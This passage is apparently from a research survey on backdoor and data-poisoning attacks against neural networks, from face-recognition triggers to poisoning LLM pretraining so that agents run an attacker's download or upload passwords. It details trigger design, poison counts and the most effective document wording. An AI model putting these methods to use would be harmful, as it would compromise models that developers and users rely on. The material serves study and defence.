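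Blending a whole image is impractical for someone standing in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried using glasses as the trigger. They pasted a picture of glasses over faces, leaving the rest of each face unchanged. In some experiments, they made the glasses faint in the training examples but fully visible during the attack.

| Key | Strength in training | Strength at use | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
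|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, with noise | – | – | 5 | 100% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 115 | 83.0% |
| Random coloured dots | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 | 97.4% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 1 | 1 | 57 | about 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | 7.3% |

Chen and colleagues give the success rate for the sunglasses as over 90% in one passage and around 90% in another. Success depends heavily on which glasses serve as the key. Thin black frames cover less of the face than sunglasses, and when the frames were faint in the training pictures, the attack almost failed with 57 examples. With 577 examples, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

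They also tested real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. To attack with one friend's face, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four, plus some digitally edited pictures. With sunglasses, the attack's success rate reached 100% for two of the five after 40 poisoned examples, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. Reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 examples at least one of each person's five photographs fooled the network, which could be enough for an intruder who can try several angles.

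None of the three defences tested was reliable. Counting the images per person failed because the numbers were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average removed no poisoned ones. The third defence used VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers had been trained on clean data, so that the poison could affect only the last layer. This made some attacks harder, and the Hello Kitty attack now needed 1,154 poisoned examples to succeed 93% of the time. But five examples were still enough for the single-photograph key, and the random dots needed only 11.

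The 57 sunglasses pictures were about one in 10,500 of the training images, whereas BadNets had poisoned at least one in ten of its digit images. But all 57 were labeled as the same person. The dataset averaged about 470 images per person, so roughly a tenth of the target's images would have shown strangers in purple sunglasses, and anyone who looked through them would probably have noticed.

### Poison with correct labels

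Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* how easily false labels can expose the standard attack. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the training set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them obviously mislabelled.

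A backdoor attack hardly works if the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", for example, the attacker would add a small black-and-white pattern to pictures of real birds and label them "bird". Even when Turner and colleagues put the pattern on a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognise the birds by their wings and beaks, so it can fit the labels without relying on the pattern.

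They solved this by making the birds harder to recognise. Using a separately trained network, they searched for small changes to each picture that would make it look as little like a bird as possible to a classifier, but still like a bird to a person. They then added the pattern and kept the correct label. During training, the victim's network can't easily classify these pictures by their contents, so it relies on the pattern. Later, it classifies a truck with the pattern in the corner as a bird. This is a clean-label backdoor, in which a human checker would accept the label on every poisoned example.

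With 75 such pictures, 0.15% of the training set, the attack worked more than half the time for half of the classes. A fainter pattern, less likely to attract attention, needed about 300. To check their explanation, Turner and colleagues removed the pattern from the poisoned pictures and tested the trained network on them. It did badly, although it classified ordinary test images well, so it had evidently learned to classify those birds by the pattern.

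To keep the labels correct, Turner and colleagues assumed a better-informed attacker, one who knew the victim's architecture and training procedure and had similar data. This helps the attacker make pictures that are hard for the victim's network to classify. Their attack still worked, though less well, when they made the pictures using a different architecture and dataset. *Narcissus* (2022) required only some representative examples of the target class and poisoned 0.05% of the training set.

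The trigger can also be missing from the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an attack by Saha and colleagues that slightly alters pictures of the target class so that the network's internal representations of them resemble those of pictures carrying the trigger. It also describes a version for text in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger words. Even a defender who knew the trigger could not find the poisoned examples by searching the training set for it.

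### Poison without a trigger

All these attacks require someone to present the trigger when the model is in use. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, considered attackers who can't do that. A retailer might want a spam filter to block a competitor's email but can't edit the competitor's messages. Someone approaching a staffed security desk may not be able to wear strange glasses. The paper's attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input without changing that input.

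Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of an aeroplane, t, as a frog. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture of a frog, b, and looks for a poisoned picture p that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

over all possible pictures x. Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network calculates for x just before its final layer. The first term pulls the picture towards the aeroplane as the network represents it, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's, with β setting the balance. The result looks like a frog, so an honest person labels it "frog". When the network trains on it, the boundary between the classes shifts to take in the poisoned frog, and the aeroplane next to it ends up on the frog side too.

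This worked reliably when the victim retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of dogs and fish with 1,800 clean training images. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They explained that the task was easy because the final layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

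When training updated every layer of the network, a single poisoned image was not enough. The early layers changed in a way that separated the poisoned frog from the target aeroplane, and the network classified the aeroplane correctly again. Shafahi and colleagues instead used 50 different frog images, each overlaid with the target aeroplane at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, this worked for 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of the aeroplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence.

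Like the attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, Shafahi's attacker did not need to see the training data, but he or she did need to know the network and its parameters. Zhu (2019) relaxed this requirement in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, making poisoned pictures that also worked on networks the attacker had not seen. The networks Shafahi attacked had all started from pretrained weights, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label attacks to networks trained from scratch.

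Shafahi and colleagues wrote that the unaltered target gains a "backdoor" into the other class, but most authors call this targeted poisoning, since there is no trigger that would make the model classify a second aeroplane as a frog. Chen and colleagues' use of a single photograph as the key is close to targeted poisoning. Shafahi and colleagues noted that an attacker who controls the labels can add the target picture to the training data with a false label. Adding five noisy copies of Satterfield's photograph is almost exactly this.

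### A fixed number of documents

Large language models have made poisoning by outsiders more practical because they learn from text that anyone can publish. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from billions of words of web text. Until 2025, researchers studying this kind of poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the text. One earlier experiment used 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Under that assumption, the attacker would have to supply more text for every larger model.

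Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic researchers. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

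The simple backdoor should make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from those before it, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

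The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, with little effect on the attack. Poisoning 0.1% of that model's training text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

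Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and again found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. They tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

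Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In the Llama experiments, though, they paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was answered with a refusal. These refusals taught the model not to comply when the trigger was absent, and a real attacker could not count on the victim to supply them.

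In its summary, Anthropic restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they acknowledged that they had not demonstrated a complete attack.

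### Tests in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the survival and complexity of backdoors together in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them in three stages on clean data to produce agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it.

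The backdoor survived, but with much more poisoned data. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about half a million documents, the largest agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths can occur naturally on a victim's machine, so the attacker would not have to add anything at the time of the attack. When the trigger was a string of rare characters instead, the rate was 10.5%. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger.

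Hu and colleagues also tried the rare-character trigger with only 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed for gibberish. The agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. This rate is weak evidence about the exact effect of dose, because it comes from a single training run and 20 times as many documents gave an even lower rate. Still, it suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for a behaviour like this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) already cautioned against assuming that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a leading model.

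The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Most of the successful ones looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and stated that the trigger calls for the command. Documents that acted out the attack as a conversation between a user and an assistant were far less successful, at 3.2% against 92.7% for the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues think that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned conversational pattern but leaves a learned claim about how computers work in place. Stated facts are also harder to filter out of web text than fake conversations.

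In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) come closest to replicating the count result. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to upload the user's passwords whenever the system date was in 2026, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the count matters more than the share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments.

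Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples does matter once they outnumber the clean ones. When the clean examples were at least as numerous, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models showed the behaviour almost only on triggered inputs. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The others often uploaded passwords without the trigger, which would make them much easier to catch. An attacker who adds a few documents to a huge collection would never come close to a poisoned majority, but somebody poisoning a small fine-tuning set could.

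The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies widely from task to task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports success rates above 90% with 23 poisoned examples, in a small add-on set of weights trained on several hundred examples. Together with the 250 documents for gibberish and the 750 or more for stealing passwords, this suggests that the number is "near-constant" only for a given behaviour and training method.

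The percentage of poisoned data still matters when an attack aims to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much corrupted text raises a language model's perplexity on clean text, and found that the relative increase is roughly C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The 1993 theorem that the Berkeley group cited also used the attacker's share of the training data and concerned a learner's overall error rate. A backdoor leaves that error rate almost unchanged, so a developer who dilutes the poison with more clean data may protect the model's general quality without removing the backdoor.

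## Backdoors planted in a finished model, its code or its hardware

Poisoning works only if the victim trains a model on the attacker's examples. An attacker who gets the model after training is too late to poison the data and has probably never seen it, since people who publish a model often keep its data private. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor. They published it as a Purdue University technical report and presented it in February 2018 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

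In their example, a company publishes a network for driving a car. An attacker downloads it, alters it so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road, and posts the altered version in a repository like the Caffe Model Zoo. The two versions differ only in their weights, so comparing the files would not show what the change did.

### Retraining without the original data

The attacker first designs the trigger. For a face-recognition network, Liu and colleagues fixed the trigger's shape, such as a small Apple logo, but not its colours. They then picked a neuron in one of the network's middle layers, preferring one with strong connections to the previous layer, and had a program adjust the logo's pixels until that neuron responded strongly. The program minimised (v − f(x))², where f(x) is the neuron's value for an input x and v is a high target value. In one example,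 the plain logo gave the neuron a value of 0.1, and the coloured one raised it to 10.

Next, the attacker needed pictures for retraining, but had no photographs of the 2,622 people the face network recognised. For each person, the program started with an average of many faces from an unrelated public collection and changed its pixels until the network classified it as that person with high confidence. Most of the resulting images look nothing like the person to a human eye, but they worked about as well for retraining as the real photographs.

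The attacker then retrains the network on two copies of each picture. The plain copy keeps its own label, and the copy with the logo gets the label of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Retraining changes only the layers after the chosen neuron. It strengthens the connection between that neuron and the target person, and weakens other connections to that person so that ordinary faces do not produce the wrong answer.

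In BadNets, the attacker chose a sticker and trained the network to notice it. Liu and colleagues instead looked for a pattern that the network already responded to, much as someone making an adversarial example would, and then trained the network to link that response to a new answer. They had already tried using an arbitrary logo, but it affected many neurons slightly and none strongly, so it was hard to train the network to link it to a new answer without disturbing the rest of the network. They had also tried aiming the trigger directly at the output for the target person, but that attack worked on 18.7% of the original faces, compared with 100% when they aimed the trigger at a neuron in a middle layer.

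They tested the full attack on five published models, four of which are in the table. "Original data" came with the model, and "outside data" came from other collections.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success, original data | Attack success, outside data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 87 hours |
| Speech recognition | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
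| Age estimation | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Positive or negative sentences | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% | under 2 hours |

The fifth model steered a car in a simulator, with a roadside billboard as the trigger. The attack left its steering error unchanged at 0.018 when the billboard was not in view, but the error rose to 0.393 when it was. The car then drifted to the right and went off the track.

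The times are for a laptop with no graphics processor. Nearly all the time went into reconstructing training pictures, which took 5,000 minutes for the face network because there were so many people to cover. Liu and colleagues conclude in the paper that they can attack a very complex network "within a single day", but their figures for the face network add up to more than three and a half days, and their conference slides give the time as "several days". This is still much less than the weeks or months of computation that the original training can take.

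The attack needed a fairly visible trigger. In one series of tests on the face network, the success rate on the original faces fell from 98.8% with an opaque trigger to 36.2% with one that was 70% transparent. The attack could also be detected from the altered network's wrong answers, which named the target person far more often than anyone else, whereas the original network's were spread almost evenly over all the people it could recognise. Liu and colleagues suggested checking for this pattern as a defence.

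An attacker could also make the altered model more attractive than the original. Liu and colleagues did this with VGG16, a well-known image classifier, by adding a public test collection to the retraining data. The model's accuracy on that collection rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the backdoor worked 99% of the time. The gain came from fitting the test pictures and did not mean the model was better at new ones, but a user choosing between the two models by their published scores would have picked the one with the backdoor.

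Some of the effect survived fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the altered age model to tell men from women. The retrained model classified 76.2% of ordinary faces correctly, about the same as one adapted from the unaltered age model. With the trigger present, the version from the unaltered model scored 74.8% and the version from the altered model 56.0%, not much better than guessing. As in the BadNets test on Swedish road signs, the earlier layers stayed unchanged, so the test shows only that the backdoor can survive light retraining.

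### A network as a bought component

In October 2017, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) approached the problem from chip design. Chip companies often buy parts of a design from outside vendors as ready-made blocks, called intellectual property (IP) cores, and the paper treated a trained neural network as another such block. For example, a system designer might buy a face recogniser for a door lock that the vendor has trained to admit a spy as well.

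Trojans in neural networks closely resemble hardware trojans in that ordinary testing is unlikely to find either. Liu, Xie and Srivastava thought the buyer of a network was in some ways worse off than a chip tester, who may have a "golden" chip, known to be clean, to compare with a suspect one. A buyer who cannot train the network has nothing to compare it with. All networks also make occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer does not prove tampering.

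The experiment used small networks trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 images of the digit 4 in printed computer fonts. The printed 4s were the trigger. Each of ten networks learned to give them a different label, from 0 to 9, and on average did so 99.2% of the time. Clean accuracy was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without a backdoor. The 99.2% average includes the network that learned to label printed 4s correctly, so only nine of the ten backdoors were harmful.

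In the attack that Liu, Xie and Srivastava describe, the trigger is a whole class of unusual inputs rather than a mark on an ordinary one. The vendor plants the backdoor by choosing the training examples, as in most of the BadNets experiments. Liu, Xie and Srivastava mention that a vendor could also hide a trojan in the network's structure or in extra circuitry, but they set this aside because existing methods for finding hardware trojans would apply.

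They were more optimistic about retraining than Gu and colleagues were in BadNets. After the buyer continued training on 12,000 clean digits, a fifth of the original number, the backdoor worked only 5.9% of the time. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points, as it did for the honest network. The results probably differ because the user in BadNets kept the layers that detected the trigger, while this buyer continued training the network as it stood.

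Retraining requires access to the weights, however, and a vendor may lock them or build them into a chip. For that case, Liu, Xie and Srivastava proposed passing every input through a second network trained to reproduce ordinary digits. This network distorted the printed 4s so badly that 90.2% of them no longer triggered the backdoor.

### An added module

The dishonest vendor trained the backdoor into a network from the start, and the attacker in the Purdue study retrained an existing one. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, left the original weights alone and attached a small extra network that recognises triggers. They describe a backdoored model with the formula

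y = g(x)·h(x) + f(x)·(1 − h(x))

Here f is the original model, g supplies the attacker's answer, and h is a switch that equals 1 when the input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. A poisoned network learns all three functions together, in the same weights. Tang and colleagues built g and h as a separate part with 32 neurons in four layers.

The module takes a 4-by-4-pixel patch of the image as input. Its triggers are the 4,368 possible patterns with 5 dark pixels and 11 bright ones. The model's final answer combines the module's output, weighted 0.7, with the original network's, weighted 0.3. On an ordinary image, the module outputs only zeros, so the original network's output determines the answer. When a trigger appears, the module's prediction has high enough confidence to override the original network's.

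Tang and colleagues call the attack "training-free". The target model needs no training, but they did train the module, using the trigger patterns and random patches of ordinary images. They could then attach it to almost any classifier in a few seconds. They tested the attack on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and gave each class its own trigger. Every trigger worked every time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

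Keeping the module separate from the network helped the attack. When Tang and colleagues used the BadNets method to plant backdoors for eight different road signs in one network, the method's success rate dropped from 97.4% to 52.3%, while their module's stayed at 100%. Neural Cleanse, a detection program that searches for unusually small changes to an image that force a particular answer, also failed to detect the module. The program follows the network's response to small changes in ordinary images, and Tang and colleagues had trained the module to give almost no response to them.

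Anyone who handles the model before its user receives it could add such a module. Gu and colleagues considered a similar design in 2017 but ruled it out, because a customer who had specified the architecture would notice the extra parts. But someone who downloads a complete model has not specified its architecture and may not check it. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the module, since the attacker never changed that data, and retraining only the original layers would leave the module in place. The simplest remedy should be to rebuild the network from a trusted description of its architecture and load only the weights that belong in it.

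### Circuits

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) considers a network whose data, training and weights have not been tampered with. The designer sends it to be made into a chip, possibly with the weights wired in permanently for speed. The attacker works at the factory or at a firm that supplies part of the chip's design, and can read the architecture and weights from the plans but has no training or test data.

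The trigger in this attack is a specific image. The attacker calculates the values that the image produces inside the network, then searches for a few neurons whose values, if changed, would make the network give a different answer. An added circuit changes those neurons' values when it detects the values produced by the image.

Clements and Lao tested their attack on a seven-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. To cause a wrong answer of any kind, the attacker had to alter an average of only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two out of 5,880. The abstract gives this figure for misclassification into "a specified class", but forcing a chosen answer took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. None of the network's answers on the ordinary test images changed. Clements and Lao ran these tests in software and only sketched the circuits, so they did not measure how easily a chip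 inspector would find a malicious circuit.

Clements and Lao saw that their attack did not fit existing classifications, which covered only attacks on the training phase and on the application phase, when the model is in use. They added a "production phase" for attacks on the physical device. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody working on adversarial machine learning had studied the security of the supply chain. That claim overlooks BadNets, although they were thinking of the companies that design and make chips.

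Checking the data or the weights would not reveal a hardware trojan, because both are clean. If the weights are built into the circuit, the owner can't retrain the network. On a chip that accepts new weights, retraining might disable the trojan by accident, since the added circuit is triggered by values that the old weights produced. The available defence is to inspect the hardware, usually by comparing it with a clean chip, but the attack makes this harder by changing as little of the circuit as possible.

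### Memory

A program that runs a neural network keeps a copy of the weights in the computer's memory. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues altered that copy while the program was running. They assume the attacker has broken into the machine and has administrator rights, which would be enough to do a great deal of other damage. They argue that changing the weights is still attractive to the attacker because investigators can eventually work out what malicious code does, but may never be able to tell what a few altered weights were for.

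The attacker prepares the change in advance by retraining another copy of the model on a poisoned dataset, which includes examples with triggers. The victim never trains on this dataset. To avoid attention, the attacker allows only a few weights to change. In a CIFAR-10 network with about 46 million parameters, changing 1,000 of them (0.002%) made the network classify 92.8% of triggered images as dogs and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.0% to 92.2%.

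The attacker did not need much data either. Costales and colleagues counted an attack as effective if it worked more than 90% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by no more than five points. With 1% of the training data and a larger number of altered weights, their attack met that standard on three of their four models and narrowly missed it on the fourth, a detector of malicious PDF files.

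The digital signatures that Gu and colleagues recommended would not catch this attack, because it leaves the signed model file on the disk unchanged. The victim could therefore restore the clean weights without retraining by restarting the program from that file, though the intruder could attack again.

### Training code

A company that trains its own network on data it trusts and runs it on secure machines probably still uses training software that strangers wrote. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by tampering only with the code in that software that calculates the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

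The tampered code calculates the ordinary loss, ℓₘ. It also makes temporary copies of the training examples, adds the trigger to them, gives them the attacker's labels and calculates a second loss, ℓₘ*. It then returns a mixture of the two:

ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓₘ*

The rest of the training software is unchanged and trains the network to reduce this number, so the network learns both tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training or the finished model. The attacker cannot test which values of α₀ and α₁ work best, so the code calculates them during training.

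In a test on ImageNet, the network's accuracy on clean images was 65.3% with or without the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network labelled 99% of images as "hen". The method could also plant more complicated behaviour, such as making a network that counted the faces in a photograph identify four particular people instead when a single pixel was off. It identified them correctly 62% of the time.

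Another backdoor made a film-review classifier label reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. It did so for 98% of these reviews, compared with 53% for the model without the backdoor. The attacker does not have to act once the model is in use, because reviewers mention Ed Wood on their own, often to say that a film is even worse than his. The file paths in Hu and colleagues' 2026 experiments worked similarly.

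A search of the company's stored data would find nothing wrong, since the triggered copies exist only in memory during training. Retraining with the same code would plant the backdoor again. The company could remove it by retraining from scratch with clean code, but would first have to suspect the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that a careful reader of the source code can find the attack. But at the time, the automatic tests in three popular code repositories checked only that the loss had the right shape, not that its value was correct. The two researchers proposed that developers publish a signed record of the calculations training should involve, so that a program could check each training step against that record.

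Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also sort backdoor attacks by what the attacker changes. Attacks that change data are "poisoning", attacks that change the model are "trojaning", and their own attack changes code. These labels overlap even within the paper. They list BadNets under poisoning in their comparison, but elsewhere cite it as an example of "model-poisoning or trojaning". They call their own attack "code poisoning", and it does train the network on mislabelled examples, though nobody adds those examples to a dataset.

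### Architecture

A user can remove a backdoor in a model's weights by training the same architecture from scratch. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that survives retraining because it is built into the architecture. The attacker puts it in published code that defines a network's layers and connections. Developers often copy such code from open-source projects, and versions of the same well-known architecture already differ in small ways, so the attacker's change might not attract attention.

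The altered architecture has an extra connection that carries the input image directly to a late layer. On the way, a fixed calculation looks for a small black-and-white checkerboard:

A = avgpool(e^(β·img) − δ)^α × avgpool(e^(−β·img) − δ)^α

Here img is the image, with pixel values from −1 for black to 1 for white. The avgpool function averages over squares of 3 by 3 pixels, and α, β and δ are constants. White pixels make the first factor large and black pixels make the second large, so A is large only where a square contains both. The network adds A to the normal values in the late layer. Usually A is close to zero and has no effect, but a checkerboard makes it large enough to outweigh the normal values. The calculation contains no adjustable weights, so training cannot change it.

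Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this with the BadNets method and with a method that edits the weights of a trained network by hand. They trained each kind of CIFAR-10 model 50 times and kept the best result, as an attacker could. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Backdoor | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
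| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

All three attacks worked when the user ran the model as delivered. The researchers then fine-tuned models of German road signs on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but the architectural one remained. When they discarded the weights and trained from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities, the two weight-based backdoors had no effect. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy to chance, and in one example the network identified every face as Will Smith.

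The attacker did not choose Will Smith as the wrong answer. The user's own training determines how the later layers respond to the disturbance, so the attacker can cause an error but cannot control which one. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that a less symmetrical architecture might allow targeted attacks, but they did not build one.

Neither 2017 definition covers this backdoor. BadNets compares the attacker's parameters with honest ones for the same architecture, but here the parameters are honest because the user produced them. Chen and colleagues required a target label, which this attacker cannot choose. Both groups had assumed that a backdoor was either learned by the network or written into its weights.

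A backdoor in a model's architecture is also one of the easier kinds to find, if someone inspects the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recommend rejecting any architecture with a direct path from input to output, or checking it for unusual components. This is harder with architectures designed by a computer program, which are often so irregular that a strange connection would not stand out. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still had no mainstream benchmark with detailed labels for malicious structures, which makes it difficult to measure whether a repair has removed the whole structure.

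## Is a backdoor a kind of poisoning?

Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition system by adding 57 photographs of people in sunglasses to its training data, leaving the rest of the training untouched. Bober-Irizar and colleagues changed neither the data nor the training, and instead put their attack in the code that defined the network's layers. Researchers call both attacks backdoors, but they disagree about whether a backdoor is a kind of poisoning or a separate class of attack, and the main surveys of the field classify backdoors differently.

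The classification matters because a company that finds an attack listed under "poisoning" will probably start by checking its training data. That would help against the sunglasses attack but not against the altered architecture.

### The argument for inclusion

The case for treating backdoors as a kind of poisoning is that poisoning means corrupting a model's training or what the training produces. Every backdoor comes from such corruption, because somebody has to give the network a rule that its owner did not want.

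Most of the doubt concerns the first premise, since many definitions of poisoning are narrower. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses a wide and a narrow definition in the same paragraph. Under the wide one, data poisoning can occur when attackers compromise the training data or "gain some control over the learning process", for example when a customer outsources training. Under the narrow one, poisoning attacks "consist of manipulating the training data". A dishonest trainer who writes the parameters by hand is a poisoner only under the wide definition.

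The narrow definition excludes many backdoors. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers these in a separate section on "non-poisoning-based" attacks. One example is an attack by Rakin and colleagues that flips individual bits of a network's weights in the computer's memory. It planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier by flipping 84 bits out of 88 million. Tang and colleagues' added module belongs in the same section.

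The wide definition includes these attacks, but it makes it hard to say where poisoning stops. It covers false photographs, tampered training code, edited weights and a swapped file in a repository. Even this definition leaves out Clements and Lao's malicious circuit, where both the training and the trained weights are clean, unless "what the training produces" also includes the chip. If it does, poisoning means any tampering with a model or the machine that runs it, and the only usual categories left outside are evasion and attacks on privacy.

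Supporters of inclusion can reply that a broad category is fine. "Theft" covers both pickpocketing and embezzlement and is still a useful word. Poisoning could likewise have subdivisions for data, code and models, since in all three the attacker changes the system instead of just sending it misleading inputs. This reply is consistent, but "poisoning" would lose most of its practical value, because defenders could no longer tell from the word where to look.

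The other reply is to keep the narrow definition and claim only that backdoors planted through training data are poisoning. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues come close to this in a shorter article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022). They list backdoors as one of three types of data poisoning, then acknowledge that some backdoor attacks tamper with the weights or the training loss, and discuss only those that use data. The narrower claim is true, but it doesn't cover backdoors planted in other ways.

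### Where Biggio and Roli put backdoors

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), one of the first surveys to classify backdoors, reviewed a decade of research on attacks against machine learning and extended the Berkeley scheme. It put backdoor and trojaning attacks among "poisoning integrity attacks", in which the attacker causes the model to make particular mistakes. This definition of poisoning is wide because it explicitly includes tampering with the trained model as well as with the training data.

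Biggio and Roli's summary table has columns for the attacker's goals (integrity, availability and privacy) and two rows, one for attackers who can manipulate test data and one for attackers who can manipulate training data. Their text describes backdoor attackers as people who tamper with pretrained networks and release them publicly for others to adopt. The table has no row for tampering with a model, so these attackers can only go in the row for training data.

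Their definition of a causative attacker, their other term for a poisoner, also supports including backdoors. A causative attacker can manipulate both training and test data, while an evasion attacker can manipulate only test data. A backdoor attack can therefore still count as poisoning even if it involves adding a sticker to a sign when the model is in use. The Berkeley group had already treated the attack on Polygraph as causative, though it too had a second step when the system was in use.

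*Wild Patterns Reloaded* continued this tradition by making backdoors a third type of poisoning, alongside indiscriminate poisoning, which causes as many errors as possible, and targeted poisoning. Biggio and Roli are among its authors, so the two surveys are not independent support for the same conclusion. The later survey recognises three settings for an attack: the victim trains a model from scratch, fine-tunes one, or outsources the training. None of these really describes the Purdue attack, in which the attacker altered a finished, published model without having its training data, but Cinà and colleagues list it under outsourced training.

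### Clean accuracy

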